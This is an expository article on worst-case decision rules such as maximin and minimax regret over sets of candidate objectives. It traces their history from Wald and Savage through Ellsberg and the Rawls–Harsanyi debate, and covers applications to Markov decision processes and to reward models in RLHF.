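# Optimising for the worst case over a set of candidate objectives

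## What it means to optimise for the worst of several objectives

Worst-case optimisation over objectives is a method of making decisions when it is unclear what to aim for. The decision-maker lists the aims that might be right, scores each option under every aim, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The usual alternative is to assign a probability to each aim and choose the option that does best on average. Statisticians, economists, moral philosophers and AI researchers have all compared the two methods. Much of the mathematics goes back to a theorem about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

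### Averages, worst cases and regrets

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers. If an option can lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its probability. One lottery in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) offers a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. For someone whose utility equals the number of dollars, its expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40, or 180. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility.

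That theory starts from a single utility function. Suppose instead that there are two, and that nobody knows which is right. Each is a *candidate objective*, and together they form the *admissible set*, the collection of objectives that the decision rule takes into account. Three options are open:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Average (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Lowest value | Largest regret |
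|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The weights in the fourth column might come from evidence. Someone might start out thinking the two objectives are equally likely to be right, then see something that had a 70% chance of happening if objective 1 is right and a 30% chance if objective 2 is right. Their updated probabilities, which statisticians call the *posterior*, would be 0.7 for objective 1 and 0.3 for objective 2. Averaging with these weights selects A, whose average is 3.5.

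*Maximin* selects the option whose lowest value across the admissible set is highest. A and B could each be worth 0, while C is worth 3 whichever objective is right, so maximin selects C. Maximin does not use the weights, so it would still select C if they were 0.99 and 0.01, which would give A an average value of 4.95.

The *regret* of an option under a given objective is the gap between it and the best available option, so A has a regret of 0 under objective 1 and 5 under objective 2. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer this criterion to maximin, which they find too conservative. Minimax regret penalises an option under an objective only if another option would have done better under that same objective. Choosing C guarantees that, whichever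 objective turns out to be right, no alternative would have been more than 2 better.

### When a coin toss helps

Now make the compromise worse, so that C is worth only 2 under each objective. Among the three options maximin still selects C, and guarantees 2. But a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 2.5 under objective 1 and 2.5 under objective 2, which beats C on both counts. A decision-maker who may randomise can therefore guarantee more than one who may not. (With C at 3, the coin is no use.)

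With a single objective, a lottery can't have a higher expected utility than the best option in it, because its expected utility is an average of the options' utilities. With two objectives, the coin works as a hedge, but the figure of 2.5 holds only until the coin lands. The decision-maker is then left with A or B, either of which is worth 0 under one of the objectives. The coin therefore helps only someone who is content to guarantee an expected value, rather than the value of the option they end up with.

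No lottery can guarantee more than 2.5, which statisticians would show by imagining a game. In the version in Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, a Decision Maker picks an act, possibly at random, and a second player, Nature, picks the state of the world without seeing that act. The Decision Maker's loss is Nature's gain. Here, Nature picks the objective instead. If Nature picks objective 1 with probability *w*, then A is worth 5*w* on average, B is worth 5(1 − *w*) and C is worth 2, and the Decision Maker's best reply is whichever of these is largest. The best reply earns 3.5 at *w* = 0.7 and 2.5 at *w* = 0.5, which is the lowest value for any *w*. Equal weights are therefore the *least favourable weights*. No lottery averages more than 2.5 against them, so no lottery can be worth more than 2.5 under both objectives,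 and the coin toss achieves that maximum.

Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* establishes that the ceiling is always within reach. With finitely many options and objectives, and with lotteries among the choices, the following equality holds:

**the highest value that any lottery guarantees = the lowest value of the best reply, over all possible weights**

Without lotteries the two values can differ, as 2 and 2.5 do here. Grünwald and Dawid extend the equality to a wide range of infinite problems, but take no position on whether anyone should decide this way.

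The maximin lottery is therefore a best reply to the least favourable weights, so someone who follows maximin behaves like someone who averages the objectives with unusual weights. The reverse does not hold, because A is also a best reply to even weights but guarantees nothing.

Unlike a posterior, which responds to evidence, the least favourable weights depend on the available options and their values under each objective. If the value of B under objective 2 rises from 5 to 10, the weights move from one half each to two thirds on objective 1 and one third on objective 2, although nobody has learned anything about which objective is right. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the decision-maker already had trustworthy weights.

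### The missing zero and the missing unit

If C returns to 3 and every value under objective 2 rises by 10, A is worth 5 and 10, B is worth 0 and 15, and C is worth 3 and 13. Under objective 2, B still beats C and C still beats A by the same margins as before, and the values under objective 1 haven't changed. But the lowest values are now 5 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, so maximin selects A.

Preferences do not completely determine the numbers in a utility function. The axioms of expected utility theory fix the function only "up to positive affine transformation", so it still represents the same preferences if it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The choice of scale is harmless with a single objective, but maximin compares values across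 objectives, so its result can depend on the scale chosen for each. This is like asking which of two cities is colder when their thermometers are unlabelled and may use different scales.

The added 10 does not affect minimax regret, because it raises the best option and the chosen option equally. Multiplying an objective, however, can change which option minimax regret selects. If the original objective 2 is multiplied by 10, A, B and C are worth 0, 50 and 30 under it. The largest regrets become 50 for A, 5 for B and 20 for C, so minimax regret now selects B. Multiplying an objective can also change which option a weighted average selects.

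| Rule (no lotteries) | Original values | Objective 2 plus 10 | Objective 2 times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | A | A | B |
| Maximin | C | A | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |

Maximin's choice stays the same after the multiplication only because the table leaves out lotteries. If lotteries are allowed, the best guarantee after the multiplication comes from choosing A with a probability of about 84% and C otherwise.

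Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, faced the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (whether one person in one situation is at least as well off as another person in another situation) from comparisons of units (how large one person's gain is relative to another's). Maximin relies on comparisons of level, while utilitarian sums and regret rely on comparisons of units, regret because it consists of differences.

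A worst-case rule therefore needs two things that the preferences do not supply: a common scale and a *zero point*, the outcome or policy to which each objective assigns the value 0. One proposal for AI systems sets the zero point at whatever would happen if the system did nothing, but this does not determine the common scale.

Scoring each objective's worst option at 0 and its best at 1 undoes both of the changes above, but it also makes the answer depend on options that nobody would take. If we add an option D, worth −95 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2, the rescaled scores of A, B and C are 1, 0.95 and 0.98 under objective 1, and 0, 1 and 0.6 under objective 2, so maximin picks B instead of C. Rescaling faces a further objection when the objectives belong to different people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with food. If one person is happy with a cheap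 diet and another finds only caviar satisfying, rescaling treats the first with cheap food and the second with caviar as equally well off, which is not obviously fair.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain aims

A cook deciding whether to add another egg to an omelette may not know whether the egg is rotten, which is uncertainty about a fact. Even a cook who knows the odds exactly may be uncertain about the objective, because they don't know how much worse a ruined omelette is than a small one.

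Worst-case rules exist for both uncertain facts and uncertain objectives. When the facts are uncertain, the set contains probability distributions, and the rule selects the act whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. The arithmetic is the same as before, with one column for each distribution, but these columns all come from a single utility function, so they share a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to the first cook's utilities raises every column by 10. Theorems about worst-case choice under factual uncertainty therefore carry over to uncertain objectives only after someone has made the objectives comparable.

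The standard model of step-by-step choice in AI, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The transition probabilities are facts about the world, and the reward function is the objective.

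Each policy also has an *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. It makes the total reward very simple to write down:

**value of a policy = the sum, over all states and actions, of occupancy × reward**

For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward function, so doubling the reward function doubles the value, and averaging two reward functions averages the values. The value of a lottery in the table of A, B and C is linear in the same way, since the table is an MDP with one state and three actions. Grand-Clément uses this linearity to prove the minimax equality for MDPs whose reward function may lie anywhere in a closed, bounded and convex set. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because changing them also changes the occupancies, so the value is not linear in the transition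 probabilities.

An agent can also learn facts from experience more easily than it can learn what its objective is. A robot can see where it has put a vase, for example, but not how much its owner minds. Grand-Clément's smallest example has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never observes its rewards can guarantee an expected total of 5 by tossing a fair coin at every step. An agent that does observe them can toss the coin once, see whether it received a reward, and take the better action from then on, which guarantees an expected total of 9.5. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes its rewards. Regan and Boutilier call observable reward a convenient fiction, true only where a simple, objective measure of performance exists.

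### Where a set of objectives comes from

The table of A, B and C can describe one person, one engineer or two neighbours, and maximin achieves something different in each case.

The first case is a person whose own values are unclear. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent, because a slightly higher army salary would not settle the matter. A set of utility functions can represent her state of mind, with some ranking the army higher and others the priesthood. Philosophers disagree about what the set stands for. If one career really is better for her and she has not worked out which, she can assign probabilities to the utility functions and average over them. If there is no fact about which is better, there is nothing for her to assign probabilities to,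 and a rule that works without them looks more attractive.

In other cases, one objective is right but unknown, as when an engineer has to write a reward function for a machine. Regan and Boutilier give several reasons why this is hard: people struggle to turn "good" and "bad" into exact numbers, there are many states and actions to score, and it is easy to confuse a state that is good in itself with one that merely leads to good states. The engineer can often supply a set of candidate reward functions instead, based on rough upper and lower bounds, answers to questions, or observations of what the user does. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least *b*?", and each answer removes part of the set. Optimising for the worst case here protects against a mistake about the reward function, and the need for that protection shrinks as the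 answers come in.

Evidence does not reduce disagreement between people in the same way. Suppose objective 1 belongs to one neighbour and objective 2 to another. Both columns of the table are now correct, and further evidence will not eliminate either. A weight of 0.7 might now mean that 70% of the street shares objective 1, rather than that objective 1 is probably right. Option C gives each neighbour 3, while A gives 5 to one and nothing to the other. Maximin is now a principle about fairness, and putting both objectives on a common scale means comparing how well off different people are.

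*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a central method for training chatbots, combines the engineer's problem with the neighbours'. In the usual process, described by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, people say which they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those preferences. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. This score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. It is learned from a limited number of comparisons, and heavy training exposes its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues take as their starting point, the proxy reward kept rising during training, while a more reliable measure of quality rose at first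 and then fell.

Different users may value the same response differently, so the objective behind the proxy is not any single person's. Wang and colleagues define the true objective as the average over users, so their worst case is taken over errors in the reward model, not over users. A policy that does well in that worst case could still serve some users badly.

The choice of zero point is also a problem for reward models. Developers commonly fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and have quite different zeros, so a developer who wants to use the lowest score across several models has to align their zeros by some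 other means. Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case regret, in which any such constant cancels, although they prefer regret because worst-case value makes the trained model too pessimistic.

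## Worst-case decision rules from Wald to Rawls, 1939–1975

### Choosing without a prior

A statistician testing a hypothesis can make several kinds of mistake, some more harmful than others. If she had a *prior*, a probability for each possible state of the world before she sees the evidence, she could choose the procedure that does the least harm on average. Many statisticians in the 1930s thought she could not justify a prior, because they took probability to mean long-run frequency, and a constant such as the speed of light has no frequency.

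In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a decision rule that needs no prior. He assigned a loss to each possible error, calculated the expected loss of each procedure in every state, and chose the procedure whose highest expected loss was lowest (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). This is the *minimax rule*, which becomes maximin when losses are written as negative values. Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) built a general theory around the rule, treating the problem as a game of the kind von Neumann had studied, with Nature as the statistician's opponent. Wald still used priors to prove theorems, but he did not treat them as beliefs.

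Wald offered little defence of the rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage recalls him saying only that it might appeal to some people. Savage supplied his own argument. If a procedure guarantees that the loss will be small in every state, a colleague who prefers another procedure, because of long experience or a tip from a broker, may be unable to guarantee as much. The argument works only if the guaranteed maximum is small, which Savage thought was often the case in statistics because observations are cheap compared with what depends on them.

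### Savage's ladder

Wald's version of the rule can make those cheap observations worthless. Savage's example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Now add a free test that gives the right answer 95% of the time:

| Option | Value if defective | Value if sound | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
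| Throw it away | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use it untested | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Test it, and use it if it passes | −1.45 | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.45 |

Maximin recommends throwing the ladder away, and would do so even if the test were right 99.99% of the time, because any chance of a false pass brings the lowest value below −1. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), recommends the test. A defective ladder means a loss of at least 1 whatever anyone does, and regret excludes that unavoidable loss.

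Regret in effect moves the zero point of each column to the best option available in that column. Wald had mostly studied problems in which the correct decision costs nothing, so the zeros were already there and the two rules agreed. (Savage remembered him as tentatively sympathetic to the regret version in conversation, but Wald never wrote about it.)

A forecasting problem from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, which Savage discusses, makes the same point with more data. Someone watches *n* tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then states a probability *q* that the next toss will be heads. The fine is (1 − *q*)² for heads and *q*² for tails. Stating one half fixes the fine at a quarter, and if the coin happens to be fair, every other forecast has a higher expected fine. Minimising the highest expected fine therefore means stating one half even after a hundred heads in a row.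 Regret subtracts the part of the fine that someone who knew the bias would also expect to pay. What remains is the squared distance between the forecast and the true bias, and the minimax-regret forecast keeps its expected value down to

**1 / (4(1 + √*n*)²)**

After 100 tosses this is about 0.002, whereas always stating one half risks a regret of 0.25.

Minimax regret does not remove the problem entirely. Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that someone following the rule would never pay anything for some relevant experiments, although Sadler (2015) finds the rule more resilient than that criticism suggests. The rule can also produce foolish choices. In 1954 Savage imagined an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same maximum regret, so the rule selects a coin toss, though almost anyone at the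 time would have refused the bet.

Even in the forecasting problem, the minimax-regret rule can improve the worst case only slightly while doing much worse in other cases. Its forecast is the observed frequency of heads, moved slightly towards one half. After 10,000 tosses, the plain frequency has a largest expected regret only 2% higher than the minimax-regret forecast, and its expected regret is 35% lower if the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Savage concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb. In a new preface written in 1971, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

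### Milnor's axioms

Two other rules need no prior based on evidence. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average value. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the second rule in February 1951. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst values (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, 2020). With a weight of 0.4 on the best value, an option worth either 5 or 0 scores 2.

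The mathematician John Milnor (1954), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the four rules by asking which axioms each one satisfies. The setting is a table with options as rows and states as columns. All four rules rank the options completely and consistently (*ordering*), take no notice of how anyone has labelled the rows and columns (*symmetry*), and prefer an option that is better in every column (*strong domination*). They also satisfy *continuity*, which rules out sudden reversals in the limit as the numbers change gradually, and *linearity*, which lets the whole table change scale together. They disagree on four other axioms:

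| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Row adjunction*: a new option does not reorder the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *Column linearity*: adding a constant to one column changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| *Column duplication*: listing a column twice changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Convexity*: an even mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

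Milnor also proved that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular group of axioms. Every group includes ordering, symmetry and strong domination. Adding row adjunction and column linearity to these three leaves only Laplace's rule. Adding continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and convexity instead leaves only Wald's, and replacing convexity with linearity in that group leaves only Hurwicz's. Savage's rule is the only one left after adding continuity, column linearity, column duplication, convexity and a weaker form of row adjunction, which covers only new options that do not raise the best value in any column.

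No rule satisfies all of them. Suppose one bet pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 if it doesn't. By symmetry, they rank equally. If we split "no rain" into "snow" and "dry", the bet on rain still ranks equally with the bet on "snow or dry", by column duplication. But by symmetry it also ranks equally with a bet on snow alone. Row adjunction lets us put all three bets in one table, so "snow" and "snow or dry" must rank equally, and the extra prize in dry weather is worth nothing. Column linearity lets us repeat that step for each kind of weather until a prize in all weathers ranks equally with no prize at all, which violates strong domination.

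The meaning of these axioms changes slightly when the columns are candidate objectives. Column linearity then requires that the choice not depend on any objective's zero point, as it does under maximin. Column duplication requires that listing an objective twice not give it more influence, which is a risk when all the objectives on a list are weighted equally. Symmetry is harder to justify than it was for the weather, because it requires the objectives to be on a common scale.

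Savage's minimax regret rule fails row adjunction, as adding an option to the first table shows. Options A, B and C were worth (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3) under the two objectives, and the rule chose C. Adding an option D worth (−2, 9) raises the best value under objective 2 from 5 to 9. The largest regrets are now 9 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 7 for D, so the rule chooses B instead of C, even though it does not choose D.

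The statistician Herman Chernoff thought this absurd, and Savage compared it to a customer who buys duck instead of chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. Savage replied that nobody claimed the rule picks the best option. He added that the behaviour looks less strange in a group, since a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose.

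### Ellsberg's urn

Milnor's rules discard all information about how likely the states are. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked at people who have some information but not enough for a single probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and four bets are available:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected prize |
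|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

Ellsberg found that people very often preferred I to II and IV to III. No probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black. The second requires "black or yellow" to be more likely than "red or yellow", and since both include yellow, black must be more likely than red.

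Plain maximin over the colours doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet has a worst prize of $0. Hurwicz's rule fails for a similar reason, since the best prizes are equal too, and the regrets within the first pair match those within the second. The choices do fit maximin over a *set* of probabilities. The chance of black lies somewhere between 0 and two thirds, and the last column of the table gives each bet's expected prize under the least favourable chance in that range. Bet I beats II, and IV beats III. (Economists later gave axioms for this rule.)

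Ellsberg proposed that people judge a bet by a weighted sum of its expectation under their best estimate and its lowest expectation, with more weight on the estimate the more confident they are in it. He did not think they looked only at the lowest expectation, which would mean ignoring any evidence they had about which mixtures were likelier. Many people still preferred red to yellow after he removed one red ball, but at some point worse odds would change their minds.

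Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues and others what they would do, then let them reconsider in the light of Savage's axioms, which the common choices violate. Several eminent theorists kept to the axioms, but others, including Savage himself according to Ellsberg, persisted in violating them.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

Savage had already applied minimax regret to groups, such as a jury or a panel, whose members share one utility function but hold different opinions about the facts. Each column of the table represents one member. He called the result "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or eleven do.

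In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from an *original position*, in which nobody knows their own class, talents or plans in life, or the odds of ending up in any particular place. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off. He called this limit on inequality the *difference principle*. Rawls compared positions by the goods that anyone would want, such as income and opportunities, which gave him a common scale without measuring anybody's utility.

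Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general rule for risky choices. He gave three conditions that make it reasonable: the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that nobody could accept. He believed the original position met all three.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined someone in New York who can keep a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires them to stay in New York, however small the risk. Harsanyi thought people in the original position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average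 utility. Suppose 99% of people in one society have a utility of 100 and the rest have 10, while everyone in another has 11. Harsanyi's rule selects the first society because its average is 99.1, whereas maximin selects the second because its worst-off members have 11 rather than 10.

Ellsberg's version of maximin can select the flight in the aeroplane example if its set of probabilities is small enough. Let the New York job be worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death minus a million. If the set includes every probability of a crash from 0 to 1, maximin rejects the flight. If it includes only probabilities up to one in a million, the lowest expected value of going to Chicago is about 99, and maximin selects the flight. A traveller can use accident records to justify the smaller set, but Rawls's choosers have no comparable evidence because he assumes they don't know the odds.

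Harsanyi also objected to the difference principle on moral grounds, arguing that it discriminates against anyone with good fortune, including good health. In his example, there is one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving priority to the worst-off means treating the cancer patient. Rawls's defence was that his principle governs the basic institutions of a society, not individual cases like this. Harsanyi saw no reason why a basic moral principle should change with the scale of the problem.

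Kenneth Arrow, another economist, also questioned the step from the original position to maximin. Rawls's conditions make that step easier to justify, but they also make maximin less necessary. If people care little about gains above the minimum, their utility functions will be nearly flat there, and maximising expected utility will often lead to the same cautious choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was never mainly about decision theory, which would mean that no theorem about choice under ignorance could have settled it. On this reading, Rawls withheld the probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between citizens, while Harsanyi assumed equal chances to model an impersonal concern for everyone's utility.

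### Which rule groups chose

It is easier to investigate whether people would actually choose the difference principle. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two predictions drawn from Rawls: that people in something like the original position would agree unanimously, and that they would choose the difference principle. Students in groups of five discussed rules for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would draw, and the rule they chose affected their own pay.

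A group choosing how to distribute income could maximise the lowest income (the difference principle), maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Among three distributions with lowest incomes of $12,000, $14,000 and $15,000 and averages of $26,000, $22,000 and $19,000, respectively, maximising the average selects the first, maximising the average with a floor of $13,000 selects the second, and the difference principle selects the third.

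The groups reached agreement easily, but rarely on the difference principle. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), which covers a larger series of these experiments, Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that more than three quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a floor, and about 1% chose to maximise the lowest income. The students were playing for a few dollars, so none of them faced the intolerable outcomes on which Rawls's argument partly rests. Still, most groups wanted protection against a low income but would not give up every gain in the average for a slightly higher minimum. Rawls had objected that mixed rules of this kind leave the height of the floor to intuition, and in the experiments the groups that chose such a rule had to agree on a dollar figure for it.

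## Economists and philosophers replace one utility function with a set, 1974–2015

### Which options survive a set of probabilities

Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities, and Harsanyi gave them equal ones. Most people making a decision are somewhere in between. A doctor may be confident that a treatment works for between 50% and 70% of patients, yet have no reason to settle on 60%. From the 1970s, philosophers, statisticians and economists described this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and then had to work out how to make decisions using such a set.

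The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974), kept as much of expected utility theory as he could. He called an option *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. (This term applies to options, unlike "admissible set", which refers to a set of objectives.) If several options are E-admissible, one can choose among them by comparing their worst cases. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley proposed a more lenient test, under which an option is *maximal* if no single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

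The poorer version of option C shows the difference. Suppose A is worth 5 in the first state of the world and 0 in the second, B is worth 0 and 5, and C is worth 2 in both. The probability of the first state can be anything from 0 to 1. A beats C when that probability is above 40%, and B beats C when it is below 60%. At least one of them always beats C, so C is not E-admissible. But neither beats C at every probability, so C is maximal. Maximin also selects C if there are no lotteries. Levi later objected to both rival rules because maximality permits C and maximin requires it, although no probability makes C the best option.

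The disagreement disappears once the agent can randomise. A fair coin toss between A and B is worth 2.5 at every probability, so C fails Walley's test too. By the minimax theorem, the two tests always agree when there are finitely many options and states, every lottery among the options is available, and the set of distributions is closed and convex.

Both tests also work for sets of utility functions, which Levi combined with his sets of probabilities. The tests don't need a common scale, because they compare options under one utility function at a time. However, several options often pass. Here A and B both pass, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

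### The axioms of maxmin expected utility

Maximin over a set of probabilities, the rule that fits the common choices from Ellsberg's urn, ranks every pair of options. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for it. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1989.) If *C* is the set, the score of an option *f* is:

**V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *f* under *P***

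With a suitable set, the same formula also gives CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of the cases.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option assigns a lottery to each state of the world. The agent can therefore mix two options state by state, for example by tossing a coin to decide which one pays out. Four of the six axioms are conventional. The agent ranks all options transitively, its preferences have no sudden jumps, it ranks one option at least as high as another if the first is at least as good in every state, and it is not indifferent among all options.

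The fifth axiom weakens *independence*, a central axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that an agent that prefers *f* to *g* still prefers *f* after mixing both, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. They call the weaker axiom *certainty independence*.

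*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) explains the restriction with an example. Suppose *f* pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while *g* does the reverse. An agent who knows nothing about the states may be indifferent between them. Mix each option half and half with *f*. The first mixture is still *f*, but the second is worth one half in both states. The agent has a reason to prefer the second mixture, since its value doesn't depend on which state occurs, but this preference violates independence. Mixing with a constant option cannot provide this hedge, because it adds the same amount in every state. The sixth axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, gives hedging its value: if the agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

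Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when its choices fit the formula for some closed, convex set of distributions. The choices determine the set uniquely, and the utility function up to its zero and unit. Because the set comes from the agent's choices, it may not match the distributions the evidence leaves open. Someone who chooses timidly despite good evidence, for example, will have a large set. But Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a statistician whose set comes from the problem itself, and in that case the axioms justify Wald's minimax rule.

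### Several utility functions

Someone who knows exactly what each career would bring may still find it hard to choose between the army and the priesthood. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok kept all the usual axioms for choice between lotteries except the requirement that the agent can compare every pair. They proved that such an agent has a set of utility functions, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. Economists call this a *multi-utility representation*. Adding 10 to one of the functions, or doubling it, changes none of the comparisons. However, many pairs remain unranked, including every pair among A, B and C.

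Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, had already axiomatised a complete ranking that scores each lottery by its lowest expected utility across the set, the simplest form of maximin over candidate objectives. He pictured a decision-maker with several selves, of whom the most pessimistic prevails. His independence axiom covers only mixtures with the best possible outcome. If all the functions give that outcome the same value, mixing it in changes each expected utility in the same way, as mixing in a constant option does in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem.

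A small example shows how much this rule depends on scale. A lottery gives an equal chance of $0 or $100, and the alternative is $36 for certain. One candidate utility function is the number of dollars, *x*. The other is the square root of *x*, which is more averse to risk. Multiplying the square root by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged:

| Score | Lottery | $36 for certain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
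| Expected utility with *x* | 50 | 36 | Lottery |
| Expected utility with √*x* | 5 | 6 | $36 |
| Expected utility with 10√*x* | 50 | 60 | $36 |
| Lowest expected utility, using *x* and √*x* | 5 | 6 | $36 |
| Lowest expected utility, using *x* and 10√*x* | 50 | 36 | Lottery |

With the plain square root, the cautious function gives the lower score for both options, so it determines the choice. Multiplying it by 10 raises its scores, so the other function determines the choice instead. Maccheroni's theorem avoids this ambiguity because the functions, including their scales, are derived from choices the agent already makes. An agent that starts with a list of candidate objectives and wants to know what to choose has no such choices from which to derive the scales.

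### Certainty equivalents

In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) convert every score into money before they take the minimum. For each utility function in the set, they calculate a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. They then score the lottery by the lowest of these amounts.

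Under *x*, the lottery in the table has a certainty equivalent of $50. Under √*x*, its expected utility is 5, so its certainty equivalent is $25. Under 10√*x*, its expected utility is 50, but its certainty equivalent is still $25, because 10√25 is 50. Adding a constant to the function or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the certainty equivalent, because inverting the function cancels the change. The lottery therefore scores $25 and the sure amount scores $36, so the rule selects the sure amount on either scale.

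Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues wanted to explain the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to favour an outcome that carries no risk. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. A second choice cut both chances to a quarter of their size, leaving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. More than half of the group took the sure 3,000 the first time and the chance of 4,000 the second time, which is impossible for anyone maximising a single expected utility. Two functions are enough to reproduce it, −exp(−0.0002*x*) and *x* to the power 0.8:

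| Option | Equivalent under the first function | Equivalent under the second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

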